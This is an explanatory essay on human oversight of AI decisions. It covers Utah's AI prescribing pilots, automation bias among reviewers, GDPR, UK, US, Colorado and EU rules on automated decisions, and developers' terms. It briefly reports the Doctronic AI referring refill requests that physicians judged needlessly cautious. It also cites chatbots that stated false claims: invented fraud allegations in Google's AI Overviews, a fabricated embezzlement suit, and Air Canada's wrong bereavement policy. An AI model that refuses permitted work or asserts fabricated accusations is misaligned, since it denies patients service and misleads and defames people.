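Utah is testing how far a state can safely reduce human review. A state office can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, and in September 2026 Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

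The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes general rules for these pilots that reduce human review more slowly. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after the AI and the physicians have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops". These are rules that require the system to block a case or pass it to a person. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

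The acne system has much less freedom than a chatbot. It uses facial images and structured medical data to choose among approved treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. These limits reduce the loss from an error, and the state also considers that loss when choosing what to test. If a wrong cream costs a patient $200 on average and the AI is wrong 4% of the time, a check that catches 70% of errors saves an average of only $5.60 per patient, which is probably less than the cost of a few minutes of a doctor's time.

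The first 100 patients provide only limited evidence of safety, because the true rate of dangerous prescriptions could be as high as 3% even if physicians find none among them. An agreement rate also counts a preference for a different cream and a missed pregnancy as equal disagreements, so the separate rule about hard stops matters. A 10% sample leaves 90% of the errors unreviewed. It is meant to show whether the system is getting worse, so that the state can intervene, and does little to protect the individual patient.

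In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

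The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only cases where the first had not approved the renewal. The second review could add approvals but not remove any, and some of the renewals the first physician approved might have failed a second review. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* give a better comparison: reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about typical cases but gives little information about rare, serious errors.

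In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a physician, who considered this too cautious 31% of the time. The state office welcomed the caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would make renewals easier to get, but each change would make the earlier safety results less relevant. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns that companies may be able to change an accepted tool significantly without the scrutiny it first received.

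The pilot's AI also does less on its own than its design suggests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the state's AI prescription renewal programme from news reports. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 board members called for a halt, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board and tightened the conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original requirement that physicians were to review 250 patients' prescriptions before the AI could act alone. That requirement now applies separately to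 each group of medicines, so good results with blood pressure pills no longer count towards antidepressants.

The design also addresses objections that would remain even if the AI were accurate. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, the company must have malpractice cover, and patients keep the right to sue. The AI can approve a refill or pass the request to a person, so only a person can make a final refusal. However, a named physician who never sees the prescription could become the kind of scapegoat Green describes, and Mello found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries.

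Utah therefore allows a model to decide individual cases alone when the options are few, the likely harm is small and people have already checked many similar decisions. A benefits agency might reasonably let a model approve simple applications on the same terms, but it would have a much weaker case for letting the model refuse them.

### What a reviewer needs

A person reviewing a model's output needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. An officer should check the assistant's recommendation against the payslips and the current government notice, not just against the assistant's own summary, which may contain the same error. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models share many errors.

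She also needs enough time to use that evidence. If her manager expects 60 reviews in a seven-hour day, she has seven minutes for each, including any interview or phone call. Records of review times can expose the problem. If she approves most long files within 20 seconds, she can't have read them, and the manager who set the target is at least as responsible as she is.

People can lose competence at work they leave to a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from becoming slower at mental arithmetic by using calculators, which are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill. Language models are less reliable and can replace the judgement people need to evaluate the models' answers. An office can slow this loss by having officers decide some cases without the assistant.

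Reviewers need the authority to overrule a model in practice as well as on paper. Some agencies require a written explanation and a supervisor's approval when staff depart from an algorithm's recommendation. This can discourage careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click, it also gives staff a reason to agree. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, people who had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure missed more errors. Asking for a short reason for every decision, including decisions to agree, would remove this difference in effort.

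The office should also monitor how often reviewers disagree with the model, but that rate alone doesn't measure whether the review works. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. One overturns 28 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones, while the other overturns 8 wrong outputs and 30 correct ones. Both disagree with the model 38 times, but the first leaves 22 errors and the second leaves 62. To detect this difference, the office can have experienced colleagues decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the model's or the officer's answers. The sample must include cases where the officer agreed with the model, because the errors she missed are among them.

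## What do laws, official guidance and developers' terms require?

Suppose a lender has a language model read loan applications and recommend whether to approve each one. A clerk makes the final decisions and has the authority to overrule the model, but in two years she has never done so. Few laws forbid this arrangement. Most give applicants rights, or lenders duties, once a system has enough influence on a decision, but the wording of that threshold varies widely between laws.

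### One clerk under six rules

The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a White House memorandum for federal agencies, new rules in California and Colorado, and state laws on health insurers.

| Rule | Words that trigger it | Does it cover the clerk's decisions? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" automated | Probably, since a 2023 court ruling | In force since 2018 |
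| UK Act | "no meaningful human involvement" | Yes, if she doesn't really consider the application | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "principal basis" | Only if the lender is a federal agency | Issued in April 2025 |
| California privacy rules | "without human involvement" | Yes, if she doesn't analyse the application, but much loan data is exempt | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
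| Colorado SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Almost certainly | Duties begin on 1 January 2027, with detailed rules still in draft in late October |
| State insurance laws | "sole basis" in Nebraska | No, but they cover staff who deny medical care | In force in several states |

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. On a literal reading, a lender could avoid the rule by having someone sign each loan refusal.

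The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The clerk follows her model even more closely than those banks followed the score.

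The ruling concerned a score from an outside company, but it would be odd if the same reasoning didn't apply to a lender that runs the model itself. It is less clear how often a person must depart from the recommendations before a court would treat the decisions as her own. Agreement alone doesn't prove that she isn't reading the files. A careful clerk who would overturn 2% of recommendations has a 13% chance of agreeing with 100 in a row (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Her chance of agreeing with 1,000 in a row is about two in a billion, so two years of records would probably show whether she reads the files.

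Under Article 22's exceptions, a lender may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. The SCHUFA ruling helps her mainly because the lender can't withhold those rights by arguing that the clerk signed the decision.

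The UK kept a nearly identical rule after leaving the EU, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting solely automated decisions. Its replacement took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). The new rule loosens the prohibition but explicitly defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". A decision therefore still counts as solely automated if a clerk clicks "refuse" without considering the application.

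However, British organisations may now make most decisions this way if they provide safeguards. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, people must receive information about a significant decision and be able to comment on it, challenge it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

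A British lender could therefore remove the clerk and let the model decide alone, as long as refused applicants could reach a person. That might be better than the present arrangement, where her signature suggests a review that never took place. But it would protect only applicants who complain, and someone who receives a plausible refusal may not suspect an error.

### "Principal basis" in federal agencies

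The White House memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the memorandum's definition as covering AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that this category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for threats to rights and threats to safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

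The phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an official who gave equal weight to a credit report and a model's recommendation would still be using high-impact AI.

The memorandum doesn't bind private lenders, or the state and county offices that run SNAP. If the clerk worked for a federal loan programme, it would plainly cover her refusals. It could also cover an ordinary AI office assistant. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common commercial AI products together instead of listing every use, but requires them to report each high-impact use individually. A chatbot that comes with a word processor therefore needs its own entry once officials use it to decide people's claims.

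### California and Colorado

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the new duties that California and Colorado impose from 1 January 2027. California's rules apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

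The clerk has the authority to overrule the model. The rules apply if she only reads its recommendation, but not if she understands the model and studies every application, even though she always agrees with it. This gives the lender a reason to make her review genuine, or at least make it look that way.

California's privacy agency narrowed its definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism. In its formal reply to comments, *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency rejected a complaint that the new version was still too broad. The rules will miss many decisions. They cover only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make most of their money from selling or sharing such information. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that lenders collect under a federal financial privacy law,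 so many loan applicants will get no new rights. Where the rules apply, a business must notify people beforehand and generally let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size. It also covers much weaker influence on decisions, since the output only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. ZwillGen points out that the law has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. A lender could still argue that the law doesn't apply because its staff examine every application and reach their own view, but it would need evidence.

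Colorado has not settled the rules that determine what evidence would suffice. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two options in August. Under both, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the decision matches it. All of the clerk's decisions would meet these conditions, including any she would have made without the output.

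Under the stricter option, the lender could rebut the presumption by showing that the clerk recorded her own judgement before seeing the recommendation, that she never saw it, or that a fixed rule decided the case. Under the looser option, the lender could rebut it by showing that she independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the decision, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide.

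The stricter option fits the evidence on reliance better. Even the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues, who had formed their own view first, often gave up correct answers. A clerk who reads the recommendation first can easily find reasons for it in the file afterwards, and neither she nor the lender may be able to tell whether those reasons were her own. A time-stamped note of her own view is much easier to check. A lender whose model is rarely wrong could fairly object that the note takes time on every application.

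The rules were still an interim draft when the department held its public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption should be narrower and that companies should have at least 12 months after publication to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI, the company behind the Grok models, could delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on time.

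### What a refused applicant in Colorado can do

If the model influenced a refusal, the lender has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the model played. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have the decision reconsidered. The Colorado General Assembly requires the reviewer to have the power to change the decision and the training to review it, to consider the available primary evidence, and not to "default to the system output". The clerk wouldn't qualify, so the lender would need somebody else to handle appeals.

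These rights have large gaps. The applicant can correct a wrong income figure, but the law doesn't require the lender to correct an opinion, a prediction or a score. She can't sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. She can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the lender's use of a model is no defence.

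The unfair case summary from the benefits office is a harder problem, because Colorado broadly exempts tools that only summarise. A summary used in a decision loses the exemption if the system makes some "other inference" that influences the outcome, and the proposed rules define that phrase to include any opinion or "characterization". A sentence such as "has repeatedly failed to report changes on time" arguably fits that definition. But the same proposals restate the exemption for summarising tools, with no explanation of how it applies when a summary contains a judgement about someone.

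### Insurers and medical care

Several states have stricter rules on how health insurers decide to refuse payment for care. A 2025 Nebraska law forbids an insurer's reviewer from using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to judge medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law goes further and bars automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly".

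Suppose the clerk works at an insurer and signs every denial that a model recommends. Under Nebraska's wording, the insurer could argue that the model's output isn't the sole basis for a denial because she signed it. A court would reject that argument if it asked, as Kupor does in the federal hiring guidance, what in fact supplies the justification, but it might not ask. In California, she couldn't make the decision without the right professional licence. The Texas wording leaves the least room for argument, though someone must still decide when a recommendation becomes part of a denial.

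All three laws protect patients against denials and leave insurers free to approve care automatically. That is sensible if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is intended for, not on how closely a clerk follows it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding whether they are eligible for public benefits.

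Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose throughout their working life, but sets no minimum accuracy. Developers must state the measured accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override or ignore their output. It also explicitly requires that those people be able to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

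The lender would therefore have to do more than give the clerk an override button. Awareness might not change her behaviour, though, since physicians in the Pakistani trial who had been trained in AI still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

None of these duties applies to the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. National Law Review (2026) confirms that these uses include credit assessment, employment and education. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. Until December 2027, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and on discrimination and consumer law.

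According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before December 2027 comes under these duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender could therefore install a system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years, although vendors often replace their language models, and a new model might well count as a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

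Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI had sufficient knowledge of it, but under the amendment they must only take measures to support that knowledge. The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary. For example, a lender needs to know people's ethnicity to compare how its model treats ethnic groups in real files, and data-protection law normally restricts that information tightly. Orrick notes that the amendment does not require anyone to run such tests.

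### Official guidance

Guidance describes the defects of language models more directly than most statutes do, but organisations can usually ignore it without penalty. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, lists 12 risks. One is "confabulation", its word for hallucination. Another combines harmful bias with homogenisation (outputs becoming too alike), and a third covers automation bias and over-reliance. The guide recommends checking the sources and citations in a model's output before and after release, and warns against judging a system by a few anecdotes. Outdated answers have no category of their own, so an agency working through the list could easily forget to test for them.

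The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models covers systems that can process text, images and other data. It warns that they can produce false, biased or incomplete statements, and that automation bias can lead health workers to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. It recommends that governments require independent audits after release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. This would help to expose poor results for small groups, which an average accuracy figure can hide.

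The UK's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells government staff to keep meaningful human control at the right stages and not to let generative AI make significant decisions by itself. It also points out that these systems produce plausible rather than accurate output. The instructions to staff are stricter than the rules for British lenders, which may automate the same kind of decision if they provide the safeguards required by law.

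### What the developers' terms allow

Developers also set rules through contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, tell users not to treat output as their "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. Users must check that output is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it.

A separate clause goes much further and bans users from using output about someone in any way that could affect that person legally or materially, such as in credit, employment, housing, insurance, legal or medical decisions. The ban applies even if the output isn't the sole basis for the decision and someone reviews it. If the clerk pasted applications into her own ChatGPT account, she would break the terms even if she checked every word. A caseworker who used a personal account to summarise a file would probably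 break them too. Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise or build on OpenAI's models have a separate contract.

Other developers drew the line differently in their recent terms and policies:

| Company and version | On relying on output | On decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Confirm accuracy independently first | A qualified professional must review advice or decisions in fields such as law, health and finance when they reach the public |
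| Google, 2024 | Not for professional advice | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk fields "without human supervision" |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot, 2025 | "For entertainment purposes only" and not for important advice | Covered only by that general warning |
| xAI, 2025 | Output may be wrong, so check it | No high-stakes automated decisions affecting a person's safety, rights or well-being |

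Google's wording has the same problem as the laws, because the clerk formally supervises the model but doesn't meaningfully check its output. xAI's ban on "automated" decisions has a similar weakness. Anthropic's requirement is clearer about who must review the output, although a qualified professional can approve everything as quickly as a clerk can. OpenAI's ban avoids these problems, but it is so broad that many people probably break it without knowing.

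Such a ban can also protect the developer legally. In Colorado, a general chatbot for consumers falls outside the new law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits them. The developer could rely on this exemption, but the lender couldn't, because it intends such a use. In a discrimination case, Colorado also holds a developer liable only for uses that the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If a clerk used a chatbot against its terms, her employer would therefore bear most of the liability.

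OpenAI's terms also cap its total liability to a user, as far as the law allows, at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is larger. Under this cap, someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if a false answer caused a much larger loss. A business that uses the service under these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over that use.

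### Do disclaimers shift the blame?

Critics of these terms argue, with some justification, that developers encourage people to rely on their products and then make them responsible for that reliance. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published the model's score on a professional medical test, but in its terms for individuals it tells users not to substitute the model's output for professional advice. Few people read the terms, and general warnings do little to change how people use an answer. Developers also know far more than their customers about how often their models are wrong, and they earn more when customers use the models more.

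Still, the warnings are true, and a developer can't check how each answer fits someone's circumstances. OpenAI can't see the payslips that a clerk can use to check a loan application. A medical score can also help a hospital choose a tool without implying that patients should diagnose themselves. It seems fairest to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. A lender would be responsible if its clerk approved every recommendation, because no change to the model would prevent that, while the developer would be responsible if the model generated a made-up fraud allegation, because nobody else could stop it.

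The most important recent ruling concerned an invented allegation of that kind. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, linked two Munich publishers to dishonest business practices. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the claims about one publisher were that it ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

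German courts had long protected search engines from direct liability for what other people's websites say. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for refusing that protection to AI Overviews. The summaries use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had no remedy, since they couldn't ask a website to delete a claim that no website had made.

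The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that people can verify the answers themselves. Experiments have found that many readers don't check AI answers, which supports the court's position. A warning also doesn't help a publisher that loses a customer who never clicked on a source. The publishers hadn't accepted any terms requiring them to verify the output, and neither has a loan applicant whose clerk uses a chatbot.

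The ruling is limited to a temporary order against repeating particular statements, and it awarded no damages. According to Security Management (2026), Google plans to appeal and says the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but an inaccurate overview can still contain a false accusation of fraud against a company.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot, which had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that another page on its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments because customers had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another, and it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

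Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defend *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. The journalist had seen the warnings, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, and partly because Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had been harmed.

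The Georgia and Munich decisions rest on different laws, but there is also an important factual difference. In the Georgia case, the false statement reached a single reader who knew to doubt it, whereas in the Munich case Google displayed it to members of the public as an answer to their search. None of these courts had to decide who is liable when an organisation acts on false output about someone else. But the Canadian airline was held responsible for its chatbot, and a federal judge held the US government responsible for the grants it cancelled with ChatGPT's help. An applicant whom the clerk wrongly refuses would therefore probably have a stronger claim against the lender than against the company that built the model.
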